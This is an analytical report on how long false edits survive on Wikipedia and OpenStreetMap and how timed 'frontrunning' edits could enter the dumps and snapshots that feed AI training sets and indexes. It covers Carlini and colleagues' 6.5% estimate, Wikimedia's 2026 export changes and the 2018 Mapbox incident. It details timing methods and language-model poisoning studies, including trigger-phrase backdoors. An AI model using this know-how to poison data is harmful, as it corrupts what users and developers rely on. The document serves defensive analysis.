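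These objections limit what anyone can responsibly test. A short test with a few mild claims does less harm, but researchers can learn little from it about slow removals or more damaging falsehoods, such as a wrong drug dose. Magnus's subjects were all dead, for example, and editors may watch articles about living people more closely. A much larger test would not solve the problem either. Anderson relays Magnus's warning that a bigger study would probably prompt more tracing and a harsher, faster response, which would change the removal times.

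### Survival at 48 hours and beyond

Based on Magnus's data, an estimated 58% or so of plausible false claims survive at least 48 hours, with a range of roughly 40% to 75%. In Cobb's small sample of mostly obvious vandalism, only 20% lasted at least a day.

There is less evidence about what happens after 48 hours, but it suggests a slow decline. If Magnus's 58% survival rate fell along Cobb's power law, between 27% and 36% of the claims would still be live after two weeks. In Kohs's experiment, 63% of the claims lasted weeks or months, and even the lower end of the interval, 44%, is above that range. The two studies used different pages and claims, so combining them into one curve is risky. Still, both results fit Cobb's account, in which patrollers catch some false claims quickly and others are found slowly, by chance.

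A curve of this shape makes the timing of an edit less important. In Cobb's sample, a claim planted an hour before a monthly snapshot has a 36% chance of being captured, compared with about 14% for one planted at a random time. In Magnus's sample, the chance with an hour's lead is 83%. If about half of plausible claims last two months, as some accounts of Kohs's test report, one planted at a random time has at least a 50% chance of being in the next monthly snapshot, and whoever planted it would not need to know when the snapshot is taken.

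Holding back new revisions for a day would only partly help. Among Magnus's claims, adding a 24-hour hold to a one-hour lead cuts the probability of capture from 83% to 58%. Extending the hold to 47 hours would not have stopped any more claims.

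## Edits timed to Wikipedia's scheduled dumps: the 2023 frontrunning study

Carlini and colleagues estimated how often frontrunning, editing a page just before a predictable dump, would have worked on Wikipedia in 2022. Their estimate for the English edition was 6.5% of pages. Later papers often repeat this figure, sometimes as if someone had planted the text, although nobody did.

Carlini and colleagues posted the preprint in February 2023 and published a revised version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. The measurements cover dumps and edits from 2021 and 2022. Wikimedia's dump system has changed since then, and the Wikimedia Foundation now calls its older type of XML dump deprecated.

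The paper also covers split-view poisoning, which affects image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later downloaders receive from it for as long as they keep the domain. A Wikipedia vandal, by contrast, usually loses control of a page within minutes, so Carlini and colleagues thought that edits made at random times were unlikely to affect a dataset.

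Dumps make the timing easier to predict. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers dumps instead, so dataset builders mostly work from those. BERT, an early language model, got more than 75% of its training words from the English Wikipedia, and its developers recommended downloading the latest dump. A vandal would need to know only when Wikimedia copies the page, not when each AI developer fetches the text.

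### Copying pages in a fixed order

In 2022 the English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran at the same time, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. A run took nearly a day, so a dump could include an afternoon edit to one article but miss a morning edit to another.

Each dump run processed articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed. If one run reached an article after six hours, the next would probably reach it after about six hours too. Wikimedia also published live information about each run, including its start time.

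The dumps did not list when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from the edits. If a dump contains an article's Monday edit but not its Thursday edit, the article was copied between the two. That gap was often several days long, but edits to the surrounding articles narrowed it. Suppose a program copied articles 1, 2 and 3 in that order. If the dump contains an edit made to article 1 at 14:00 but lacks an edit made to article 3 at 14:40, the program reached article 2 between those times. The same reasoning gives every article in the block an earliest and a latest possible copying time.

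The researchers then fitted a straight line through these ranges for each program. On average, the line was 27 minutes from the farther end of an article's range. They used one dump to predict copying times in the following dump, and most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed.

The runs became slightly faster over time, so the predictions tended to be too late. (The caption to the paper's chart of these errors seems to describe the opposite bias.) Predicting too late is worse than predicting too early, because an edit made after the page is copied misses the dump however long it survives, while an earlier edit may still be there when the page is copied.

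### How long editors took to revert

For the other half of the estimate, Carlini and colleagues collected all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They classed an edit as a revert if its comment contained one of a fixed set of words or phrases that editors often use when undoing something. The time to revert was the interval between that edit and the one immediately before it. The paper reports four points on the resulting curve:

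| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits still live |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 35% |
| 1 hour | 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

Half the reverts came within five minutes, but between 30 minutes and an hour the share of edits still live fell by only three percentage points. Predicting the copying time to within half an hour instead of an hour would therefore only slightly improve an edit's chance of survival, provided the edit came before the copying in both cases.

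From one hour to one day, the curve falls about as fast as a power law with an exponent of 0.37, within the range of 0.25 to 0.40 that Cobb fitted in 2009 to the slow end of a much smaller sample of 25 cases. The agreement is some evidence that the slow part of the curve was not peculiar to Cobb's sample, although neither study followed only confirmed damage over a long period.

Carlini and colleagues also give 2.5 hours as the average time to detect vandalism, citing the same curve. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 10% of reverts took more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that took between an hour and a day raise the minimum to about 2.6 hours. Unless the percentages are heavily rounded, the average probably excludes the slowest reverts or caps their times.

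Finding reverts by their comments also makes them look faster than they were. Suppose a vandal edits a page at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:50, and someone restores the original text at 11:00. Carlini and colleagues, who acknowledge this bias, would record one revert after ten minutes, although the first damage had been live for an hour.

*WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the April 2026 dump of French Wikipedia, instead identifies reverts by exact text matching. In the example, this would give three reverted edits, live for 60, 40 and 10 minutes. Exact matching also finds reverts that aren't labelled as reverts in a comment, but it misses partial reverts.

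Neither method distinguishes damage from other reverted edits. Zhou and colleagues found that, of 12,666 article edits reverted within 48 hours, newcomers had undone 1,375 (11%) themselves. Most of these self-reverted edits were tests or small mistakes. How fast editors undo their own typing errors is a poor guide to how fast a stranger will notice a false date.

The curve also leaves out edits that nobody reverted, so more than 32% of all bad edits must still be live after an hour.

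### From two measurements to 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues added about 30 minutes of prediction error to about 30 minutes of uncertainty in the reconstructed times, and concluded that an edit could be made within an hour of the copying on average. About 32% of reverts took longer than an hour, which seems at first to put the probability of capture at 32%.

But an edit can be within an hour of the copying on either side. If it comes an hour early, it has about a 32% chance of still being live. If it comes a minute late, it has none. The full estimate includes both ways to fail, with an average over all N pages in the wiki:

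A(a) = (1/N) Σ Iᵢ × S(Lᵢ − eᵢ)

Here eᵢ, the time of the edit to page i, is the predicted copying time plus an adjustment a. A negative a makes every edit earlier by the same amount.

The term Iᵢ deals with edits that come too late. It is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest time the dump could have copied the page, and 0 otherwise. An edit within the range of possible copying times gets a 0, although it may well have been in time.

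The term S(Lᵢ − eᵢ) accounts for edits that come too early. S is the survival function from the revert data, and Lᵢ is the latest time at which the dump could have copied the page. The calculation requires the planted text to last until Lᵢ, although the dump may have copied the page well before then.

The formula therefore uses the earliest possible copying time for one test and the latest possible time for the other. A page can't have been copied at both times, so the result is a lower bound on the share of edits captured, given the revert curve.

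Three invented pages, each predicted to be copied at noon, show how much this matters. The survival figures come from the table above.

| Invented page | Possible copying times | Edit at 12:00 | Edit at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12:10 to 12:30 | 35% | 32% |
| Second | 11:50 to 12:30 | 0% | 32% |
| Third | 11:35 to 12:00 | 0% | 35% |
| Average | | 12% | 33% |

If the edits are made at noon, only the first page counts. The second doesn't count because the dump might copy it ten minutes before the edit, even though most of its possible copying times fall after noon. Making the edits half an hour earlier gets all three in before the dump copies the pages, and lowers the first page's chance of success by only three percentage points.

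Carlini and colleagues tried various adjustments on the real data and kept the one with the highest average, 6.5%. This is far below 32% because many pages contribute zero and edits to others have to survive until the end of a wide range. For example, if every edit that passed the lateness test had a 32% chance of survival, an average of 6.5% would mean that only about one in five passed.

It is unclear why a larger adjustment did not give a better result than 6.5%. If every edit came a full day before the predicted time, nearly all would be early enough and about 10% would survive the day, so the average should be close to 10%. The best adjustment can't give less than that if the published curve and timing errors are right. Wide ranges of copying times don't explain the difference, because a few extra hours hardly lower survival after a day. Carlini and colleagues report neither the adjustment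 they chose nor the range they searched. They may have tried only small shifts, in which case their method would support a higher figure.

### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text often used to train multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were higher than the English estimate. The researchers left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the dumps for the period, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

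The researchers attribute the higher figures mainly to more predictable copying. A small wiki takes less time to copy, so the schedule has less time to drift. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the copying speed steadier. Some larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, had estimates close to the English one.

A low estimate may not mean that an edition was safe. The researchers inferred copying times from edits, so when a wiki had few edits, they could only place each copying time within a wide range. Wide ranges reduce the lower bound, even if the real schedule was perfectly regular. Carlini and colleagues give this as the reason for the very low estimates for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian. The ranking of languages therefore depends partly on how precisely the researchers could reconstruct the timing of each dump.

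The revert data for other languages are also weaker. The researchers, none of whom actively contributed to any edition of Wikipedia, looked for words that roughly meant "revert" or "undo", checked samples of comments containing them, and accepted that each list would be incomplete. Many of the reverts they found were automated, and bots tend to act quickly, so human reverts in these languages may be slower than the curves suggest. Revert times on the 2024 election pages also differed widely between languages.

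The finding that many smaller editions were at least as exposed as the English one is plausible, since smaller editions have shorter dumps and less patrolling. The exact figure for any one language is much less certain.

### What the estimate assumes

The 6.5% estimate assumes one edit to every page. For the 7.2 million articles in the English Wikipedia's June 2026 dump, that would mean more than 80 edits a second during a run of less than a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks accounts and internet addresses that cause damage. Carlini and colleagues left both measures out of the calculation, and they say these would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5%.

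The 6.5% figure makes more sense as an average for single edits than as the share of the encyclopedia that one person could have altered. If someone had picked a random English article and made one edit timed by this method, the chance of capture would have been at least about 6.5%, assuming that editors treated it like the reverted edits in the sample.

The formula treats the chance per edit as constant, but it should fall as one source makes more edits, even apart from rate limits. The revert curve comes mostly from unconnected edits by different people. When one person makes many edits, editors can trace them, as they probably did with Halavais's errors.

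Other simplifications lower the estimate. Carlini and colleagues allowed only one attempt per page, and they note that someone interested in a particular article could try again after a revert. This would raise the chance of success for that page, but it would also draw attention. Administrators can block an account or restrict who may edit the article.

The type of text matters more, since the sample includes obvious vandalism. Of Magnus's plausible claims, 83% were still live after an hour, compared with 32% of the reverted edits here. Raising the survival rate in the formula by the same proportion would increase the estimate from 6.5% to about 17%. This adjustment is crude and based on 36 claims.

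Choosing the best adjustment with hindsight has the opposite effect. Carlini and colleagues call it a cheat but don't consider it a major limitation, since data from earlier dumps could have supplied a good value in advance. That seems reasonable, because they fitted only one number to a very large set of pages, with little risk of fitting random noise. A sudden change in the speed of a run would be a bigger problem, because it could make a value that worked for one dump fail for the next.

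The 6.5% figure is probably too low for a single plausible edit to one page, but almost certainly too high for a campaign across a large part of the wiki.

### How much timing adds

Frontrunning is a concern only if it works better than editing at any other time. Carlini and colleagues do not estimate the chance that a randomly timed edit ends up in a dump, but their revert data allow a rough comparison.

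With two dumps a month, the average gap was about 15 days, or 365 hours. If the average bad edit lasted 2.5 hours, a bad edit made at a random moment would have had a 0.7% chance of being in the next dump. The estimate of 6.5% for a timed edit is about nine times as high.

However, the average of 2.5 hours is probably too low. If the curve kept falling after the first day at the same rate as between one hour and one day, random timing would give about 6%, almost the same as the estimate for frontrunning.

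The second comparison understates how useful timing is, because only the 6.5% is a worst-case figure. An edit that actually came one hour before the copying would have a 32% chance, more than five times the 6%. Some of the slowest reverts in the data were disputes or routine maintenance, so real damage may not have lasted as long as the extended curve implies.

The advantage of timing an edit therefore depends on the few reverts that take days or weeks, which Carlini and colleagues did not describe. Timing helps most with conspicuous text that editors would otherwise remove long before the next dump.

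### What later papers made of the figure

In a 2023 talk, Carlini and colleagues summarized their result as "We can poison >5% of English Wikipedia". In later papers, this became a stronger claim.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested how planted text in the training data affects a language model. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch and replaced 0.1% of the data with text designed to cause one of four faults. Three of the faults were still measurable after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. One of them, producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

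Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a language model's training data. They wrote that the frontrunning study had demonstrated the poisoning of at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. They multiplied the two percentages and concluded that someone could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone.

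The 6.5% estimate was for pages, but a planted sentence is only a small part of a page. If the average article has 1,000 tokens and the planted sentence has 30, altering 6.5% of the pages would affect about 0.2% of Wikipedia's tokens and 0.008% of the training data. That is above the lowest level at which the gibberish attack worked, but less than a tenth of the 0.1% used for the other attacks.

To reach 0.27%, someone would have to replace the full text of every captured page. Editors and bots notice a replaced article much sooner than a changed sentence, so the revert curve would no longer apply. The planted documents in these experiments were also imitation chats between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in an encyclopedia. The experiments are good evidence about the effect of poisoned data, but the calculation does not show that Wikipedia edits could supply enough of it.

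Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write that the earlier researchers "poison Wikipedia", which also suggests a real attack. Graf and colleagues object that Wikipedia is too small a target because it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training collection. 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of those documents.

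Percentages can also make the risk look too small. Even 0.1% of the English Wikipedia is more than 7,000 articles, and Graf and colleagues cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, whatever the size of the model or its training data. The researchers chose the contents of those documents for that purpose, however, and a similar passage would have to get past Wikipedia's editors and then the filters that clean training data.

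Wikipedia's share of the text in an AI index hardly matters, because a retriever picks out passages about the question. It is more useful to know the chance that a snapshot captures the one page with the false sentence while the sentence is still there. The frontrunning formula averages this chance.

### No edits, and a warning to Wikimedia

Carlini and colleagues only downloaded public data and made no edits to Wikipedia. They acknowledged that planting text and timing its removal would have been more accurate, but considered it unethical. Their approach avoided the harm that Kohs's experiment caused.

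The study also did not test the last step, which would have meant timing an edit, waiting for the dump and checking whether the text was there. The evidence that copying times can be predicted is strong, because the researchers could compare their predictions with real dumps. The evidence about survival is weaker, because it comes from edits that other people made for other reasons and at other times. For instance, if editors had watched pages more closely just before a dump, the estimate would not reflect it.

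The conference reviewers valued the measurements, but one of their two main concerns was that the attacks seemed to work only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked such checks. They were referring to cryptographic hashes, short codes used to detect whether a file has changed since the code was recorded.

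Hashes can stop split-view poisoning, because the image from the expired domain no longer matches the recorded hash, but they don't help against frontrunning. The planted sentence is already on the page when Wikimedia makes the dump, so a hash would only confirm that the downloaded copy matches the dump, including the planted sentence.

The reviewers also wanted more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones, and of whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale. The published reply does not address this. Feasibility at scale is the more serious concern for Wikipedia, because reaching the 6.5% figure would require so many edits.

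Before releasing the paper, Carlini and colleagues described the attack to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability. Carlini's team later recommended, as defences, that Wikimedia copy pages in random order or hold back each copy while editors' reverts came in.

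## Wikipedia's snapshots since the change of January 2026

Since Carlini and colleagues measured Wikipedia's dumps, Wikimedia has built a second system for copying its wikis. The old system still makes one widely used file, pages-articles. The new one exports text from an internal table that Wikimedia updates daily. Wikimedia has not documented a cut-off time for each page in either system, so the 2022 estimate of 6.5% cannot be applied to current copies.

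### One dump a month

The Wikimedia Foundation decided on the change at a meeting on 12 January 2026. It stopped the mid-month dumps, leaving only the run on the 1st of each month, and began publishing the new system's files, called MediaWiki Content File Exports. It also marked the old full-content XML files as deprecated, which means they are still available but people should stop relying on them.

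The run due on 20 January never started, and some users found out only when their software stopped working. After one of them complained, a staff member agreed that the Foundation should have announced the change first.

The pages-articles file contains articles, templates and file descriptions but no talk or user pages. In May 2016, the English Wikipedia was 57 gigabytes without those pages and 128 gigabytes with them, according to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*. The new exports include no equivalent file, so anyone who wants only the articles must download everything and filter it.

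Wikimedia Foundation staff wrote that they had no plan to remove pages-articles, and that the deprecation covered only the files with all current pages and the files with full page histories. However, the Foundation's downloads page labels the old XML dumps as deprecated without exempting pages-articles. The file's long-term future is uncertain. The task *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, lists turning off the old system's XML export among the project's aims.

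### From an edit to an export file

In the new system, a page's text passes through two internal tables before it reaches a file. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes the basic design. Every edit produces a message in a stream, which software uses to add the new text to a history table that holds every revision of every page. By February 2026 Wikimedia was updating this table hourly and checking it for gaps once a day, according to a staff note in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Get "edits hourly" on a daily basis*.

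The second table keeps only the current revision of each page. Software updates it by comparing it with the history table and merging in whatever has changed, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike* explains. Each daily update processes about 25 terabytes of data, according to the project's final report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

Separate jobs export the two tables on the 1st of each month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. The history files include reverted revisions and the edits that undid them by design, so they contain a bad edit however briefly it was live. Most AI indexes need only one version of each page. If an operator uses the current-revision files, or takes the last revision of each page from the history files, a bad edit enters the index only if it was the page's latest revision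 at the cut-off.

### When a page's text is fixed

In 2022, an article's cut-off was the moment the dump reached it. In the new current-revision export, the text is already in the table when the export begins. The first and last pages written to a file may therefore date from the same daily update, even if the export took hours. This suggests that a whole wiki has close to a single cut-off, but Wikimedia has not documented one.

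The table could change while the exports are running. In an early run of the history export, the 26 largest wikis took almost six days because the system processed them one at a time, and the English Wikipedia alone took more than 26 hours. Exporting only current revisions should be faster, but a daily update could still happen between the exports of two wikis or partway through the export of a large one. It is unclear whether an export keeps reading the version of the table it started with.

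Some changes also reach the history table late. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*, an engineer compared the table with the wikis' databases for one day in August 2025 and found 4,498 discrepancies among about 1.4 million changes, or 0.3%. A colleague later argued that this method overstated the problem, and a revised check of one day's edits to the German and Italian Wikipedias found nothing missing. Late changes are evidently rare, but when one is a revert, the export can contain a bad revision that editors had already undone.

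A failed daily update would also move the cut-off back. The next update would pick up the missed changes, but an export made before then would use text a day older than usual. xcollazo counted 174,012 revisions to the English Wikipedia in one day, 15 March 2026.

The old system, which makes pages-articles, works in two passes. The first lists the pages and revisions to include, without their text. The second, which takes most of the time, fetches the text of those revisions. The first pass therefore sets each page's cut-off. If an editor reverts a false sentence between the passes, the second pass should still fetch that sentence, because the listed revision remains in the page's history. The FAQ does not give one cut-off for all pages.

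In both systems, time passes between the cut-off and the finished file, but this delay is a hold period only if Wikimedia applies the reverts made in the meantime. Suppose the current-revision table picks up a false sentence at 8:00, an editor reverts it at 9:00, and the export reads the table at 10:00. The file will contain the false sentence even though the live page will have been correct for an hour. The original design allowed a delay of up to two days in writing the files. If the cut-off comes at the start of that delay, the copy will miss up to two days of repairs.

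### Why the 6.5% estimate no longer applies

Carlini and colleagues relied on several properties of the 2022 dumps. The table compares those properties with what Wikimedia has documented about its current copies, including the snapshots sold by Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service.

| Property in 2022 | pages-articles | Content File Exports | Enterprise snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
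| Regular public schedule | Yes, monthly | Yes, monthly | Monthly for free accounts |
| Separate cut-off for each page, in a fixed order | Fixed order documented, cut-offs not | Not documented | Not documented |
| Nearly the same speed in every run | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| No hold period | No hold documented | No hold documented | No hold documented |

The pages-articles file is the closest to what Carlini and colleagues studied, and it may still have the same weakness. The 2022 predictions depended on each run taking about as long as the last, but the Foundation has since moved the old system to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Nobody appears to have published a new measurement since then.

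Even if the Content File Exports were perfectly steady, they would not reproduce the 2022 conditions, because a page's text is fixed at a different time from when the page is written to the file. The chance of capturing a timed edit could now be higher or lower than 6.5%.

The revert times in the 2023 study are easier to reuse because they reflect how editors behave rather than how dumps work, but they are now several years old.

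### Snapshots and feeds for AI companies

Wikimedia Enterprise offers a whole wiki as a snapshot, a single article on demand, or a real-time stream of edits, page creations and deletions. The stream is also available as hourly files. Free accounts get snapshots refreshed monthly, and paying customers can get them more often. An on-demand request returns the latest revision, so the cut-off is roughly the time of the request.

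Enterprise lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral AI among its customers. It announced partnerships with all of these except Google to mark Wikipedia's 25th birthday on 15 January 2026. Mistral's agreement runs for three years and covers data for its AI projects, such as the assistant Le Chat.

The list does not show which feed each company uses, so we cannot tell from it how long a bad revision would stay in Perplexity's index, for example. Wikimedia Enterprise's news page has more detail on some smaller customers. GNOMI uses both snapshots and on-demand requests for an AI news agent. Aligned AI, which makes products for families, stores snapshots on users' devices so they can search Wikipedia offline. A false sentence in one of those copies would stay there until the device received a newer snapshot.

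Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes a snapshot as "a photograph of Wikipedia as it stood at one point in time". The phrase comes from an introduction for customers rather than a technical specification, so it may not mean that every page has the same cut-off. A sample record in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Write an Airflow sensor to detect Enterprise Snapshots* gives a single modification date, 2 January 2026, for an entire snapshot of German Wikipedia articles. That date could be when the text was captured or when the file was finished.

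The dataset in the Hugging Face article is a free copy of the English and French Wikipedias from May 2026, with about 10.5 million articles. Until Enterprise replaces the files, every download contains whatever was on those pages in May. Enterprise considers such a snapshot usually fine for training a model but recommends current data for systems that answer users' questions, because Wikipedia keeps changing. However, a system that copies pages more often also picks up more short-lived edits, which can include planted text.

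### Rare copies and frequent copies

Take again the ten invented edits, of which five last 5 minutes, three last 5 hours and two last 5 days. If people make them at random times, and each new copy immediately replaces the previous one in an AI index, the results are:

| How often the index is updated | Edits captured | Average time in the index per captured edit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 3.5% | 30 days |
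| Daily | 26% | 4 days |
| Hourly | 54% | 2 days |
| With every change | 100% | 25.5 hours |

The average over all ten edits is still 25.5 hours, however often the index is updated. Monthly copies miss nearly all the five-minute pranks, but any that are copied remain for a month.

Frequent updates help much more against timed edits. If each edit comes an hour before a copy, five of the ten are captured whether copies are monthly or daily. But daily copies cut the average time in the index across all ten edits from 15 days to 31 hours, because the next day's copy removes the three edits that last five hours.

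The January change cut Wikipedia's free dumps from 24 a year to 12, so fewer dumps can capture a bad edit. But an index that uses every dump now keeps a bad revision from the 1st for about a month. It used to keep that revision for 19 days, until the dump of the 20th replaced it.

Real edits may be captured far more often than the ten invented ones, only two of which were reverted slowly. In xcollazo's count, 35% of reverted revisions were not reverted until a later calendar month. A copy made at the start of the month after the edit could have included their text, unless other edits had changed it first. Many of the revisions in the count were not damage, but it shows how much a monthly capture rate can depend on slow reverts.

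All these comparisons assume that each new copy replaces the previous one in the index. If a company keeps the old copies, copying more often only increases the number of bad revisions it stores.

A real-time index also has to process every revert. If a company's software receives the edit that adds a false sentence but misses the message about its removal, the index will keep the sentence until another edit to the page arrives or the company checks its copy against Wikipedia. Wikimedia runs a daily check of this kind on its own history table. A company that uses the stream without such a check could keep a few bad revisions longer than a company that downloads a fresh snapshot every month.

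### No documented hold period or random order

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of ten image datasets about split-view poisoning, and six of the datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks. They report no such change at Wikipedia after their warning about frontrunning. In its published plans for the new exports, Wikimedia does not mention copying pages in random order or holding back revisions to allow time for reverts. If it adopted either defence, it does not appear to have announced it.

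Engineers gave simpler code, more reliable exports and service levels they could guarantee as reasons for the new system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains that each successful export now comes with a list of SHA-256 checksums. Like other hashes, these do not protect against frontrunning.

Freezing the text in a table before exporting it may have accidentally made frontrunning harder, but it could also have made frontrunning easier if many pages now share one cut-off. The new system already has most of what a hold period would need. The history table contains every revision with its timestamp, and Wikimedia updates it hourly. An export could use this table to skip revisions less than a day old, or to look for reverts made since the cut-off.

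However, the engineers have aimed for fresh text. An early draft called for 95% of changes to reach the history table within 24 hours. That would make a hold period more effective by bringing in reverts quickly. But an export that skipped every revision from the last day would also leave out good edits, including corrections and breaking news. Wikimedia would have to give all its users a slightly older encyclopedia to keep out some of the bad edits.

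## Reverted text that resurfaced weeks later: OpenStreetMap and Mapbox, 2018

A company that copies text from another source can publish an edit weeks after the source has undone it. In August 2018 the map company Mapbox published an antisemitic name for New York City that a user had entered 20 days earlier in OpenStreetMap, one of Mapbox's sources. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had removed the name within about two hours.

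OpenStreetMap is a free world map that people edit much as they edit Wikipedia. Mapbox combined it with many other datasets and supplied the result to apps such as Snapchat and Citi Bike, New York's bike-hire service.

### About two hours at the source

On 10 August an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York and several of its landmarks, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) reports that the community found and fixed the damage within two hours and blocked the user.

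The project hurriedly issued that statement on 30 August and wrongly dated the vandalism to a month earlier. Gallagher (2018) reported in *Data vandal changes name of New York City to “Jewtropolis”* that Nelson de Oliveira, of the OpenStreetMap group that deals with vandalism, said it was 20 days old. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *is showing old vandalized version of OSM* (2018), a user complained at the time that Wikimedia's maps still showed the slur although OpenStreetMap had fixed it. Staff were treating the complaint as urgent by the evening of 11 August. So even if the two-hour figure is wrong, the repair took less than two days.

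Gallagher's article also includes a statement from Mapbox that the label was deleted within an hour. That refers to Mapbox's own map on 30 August, so it is not the time OpenStreetMap took to revert the edit.

Damage to a big city's label could last much longer than two hours. *Paris is a bicycle shop* (PlaneMad, 2017) describes an edit that renamed Paris "France" and marked the city as a bicycle shop. A member of Mapbox's data team found and reverted it after 27 hours. About six months earlier, someone had changed the city's French name to "Algerie", and the wrong name stayed up for four hours. A daily copy has about an 8% chance of capturing a randomly timed edit that lasts two hours, a 17% chance for one that lasts four, and a 100% chance for one that lasts 27.

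### The daily copy on Wikimedia's servers

Wikimedia's maps, which appear in Wikipedia articles, also use OpenStreetMap data. In 2018 the servers fetched new data once a day, starting at around 1:30 a.m., and took about six hours to redraw most of the map images. An engineer tentatively concluded on Wikimedia Phabricator that the servers had picked up the slur on 11 August and the correction on 12 August.

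If the slur was live for no more than two hours, and the servers copied the map as it stood at 1:30, the user made the edit less than two hours before then. Nothing suggests that the user knew about Wikimedia's schedule.

Fetching the correction did not immediately fix what readers saw. The servers had redrawn at least one image of the area correctly by 5:26 a.m. UTC on 12 August, but a cache, which stores recently used images so that the servers need not send them again, could keep the old version for up to 24 hours. An engineer emptied the cache at 3:43 that afternoon. Another participant in the discussion thought storing images for an hour would be plenty, but the engineer wanted to study the effect on performance before shortening the storage time.

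The slur was on Wikimedia's maps for at most about a day and a half. No Wikimedia filter caught it, but the next day's data replaced it without anyone having to recognise it as vandalism.

### From Mapbox's review to the public map

Mapbox handled changes one at a time. In *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, its chief executive, Gundersen, wrote that the company's validation system reviewed all OpenStreetMap edits before they could reach the Mapbox map. The user therefore did not need to time the edit well for Mapbox to capture it.

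According to The Map Room, Mapbox's software flagged the new name on 16 August, six days after the edit. Gundersen described the detection as immediate, which may mean that the software flagged the edit as soon as it received it. The software marked the change as significant because New York is a major feature on the map. It did not treat the word "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word is common in valid labels. A human reviewer then approved the change by mistake.

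Villarreal (2018) reported in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* that the same person had attempted more than 80 changes. Mapbox's software held all of them for review, and reviewers let only this one through.

The name went live on Mapbox's map at 8:30 a.m. UTC (4:30 a.m. in New York) on 30 August, and users of Snapchat, Citi Bike, Foursquare and other services saw it. Gundersen put the exposure at four hours, and VentureBeat reported about the same, from roughly 5 to 9 a.m. New York time.

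Other reports said the slur was public for a much shorter time. Bloomberg's *‘Digital Graffiti’ on Mapbox Highlights the Pitfalls of Open Data* (2018) put it at roughly an hour, and Villarreal put it at less than an hour. These figures may be Mapbox's response time instead, since the company fixed the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the problem. By Gundersen's figures, the slur had been public for about three hours by then.

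Some users may have seen it for longer because their devices had stored the map. The property site StreetEasy replaced the affected maps on its own pages while Mapbox worked on a fix, according to Kearns.

### Why the revert did not stop publication

When Mapbox's software flagged the name on 16 August, OpenStreetMap had been showing the correct one for days. Comparing the flagged name with the one on OpenStreetMap would have shown that volunteers had already rejected the change. The same comparison would have worked on 30 August, when Time found no slur on OpenStreetMap's own site.

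Gundersen's description of the review covers the label's wording, the place's importance and a human reviewer's decision, but not a check on whether OpenStreetMap had since undone the edit. Either Mapbox had no such check or the check failed. OpenStreetMap blamed delayed processing as well as human error, so the revert may also have been delayed in the same system. Mapbox's statements do not explain what happened to the revert, or why an approved change took two more weeks to appear.

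The edit lasted two hours, so even a one-day hold would have stopped it if followed by a check for reverts. The actual delay before publication was 20 days, but without that check it only postponed the slur's appearance.

Mapbox instead relied on people to recognise bad edits. On an average day it reviewed about 70,000 changes and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, or one for every 1,400 changes. It is unclear how many of these changes people looked at. Gundersen gave 70,000 as the number reviewed, with at least one person approving each review, while Mapbox's *Response to Hate Speech Attack* gave it as the number that software flagged for people to check.

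Most flagged changes were probably harmless. Two weeks before the New York edit, manoharuss (2018), in *Validation talk at SOTM Milan*, advertised a talk on Mapbox's "bulletproof protection" against vandalism. In the comments, an OpenStreetMap user objected to treating flagged edits as vandalism. The user wrote that at most three of the last six vandalism reports to the project's own working group were actually vandalism. Reviewers who see mostly honest mistakes and ordinary updates can easily get used to approving flagged edits.

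At 50 malicious edits a day, Mapbox would still publish about two a year even if reviewers wrongly approved only one in 10,000.

Still, the filter kept the rest of the user's edits off Mapbox's map, while Wikimedia's unfiltered copy also picked up other vandalism. But the filter lacked a second, independent source of evidence for the rare case in which a reviewer made a mistake.

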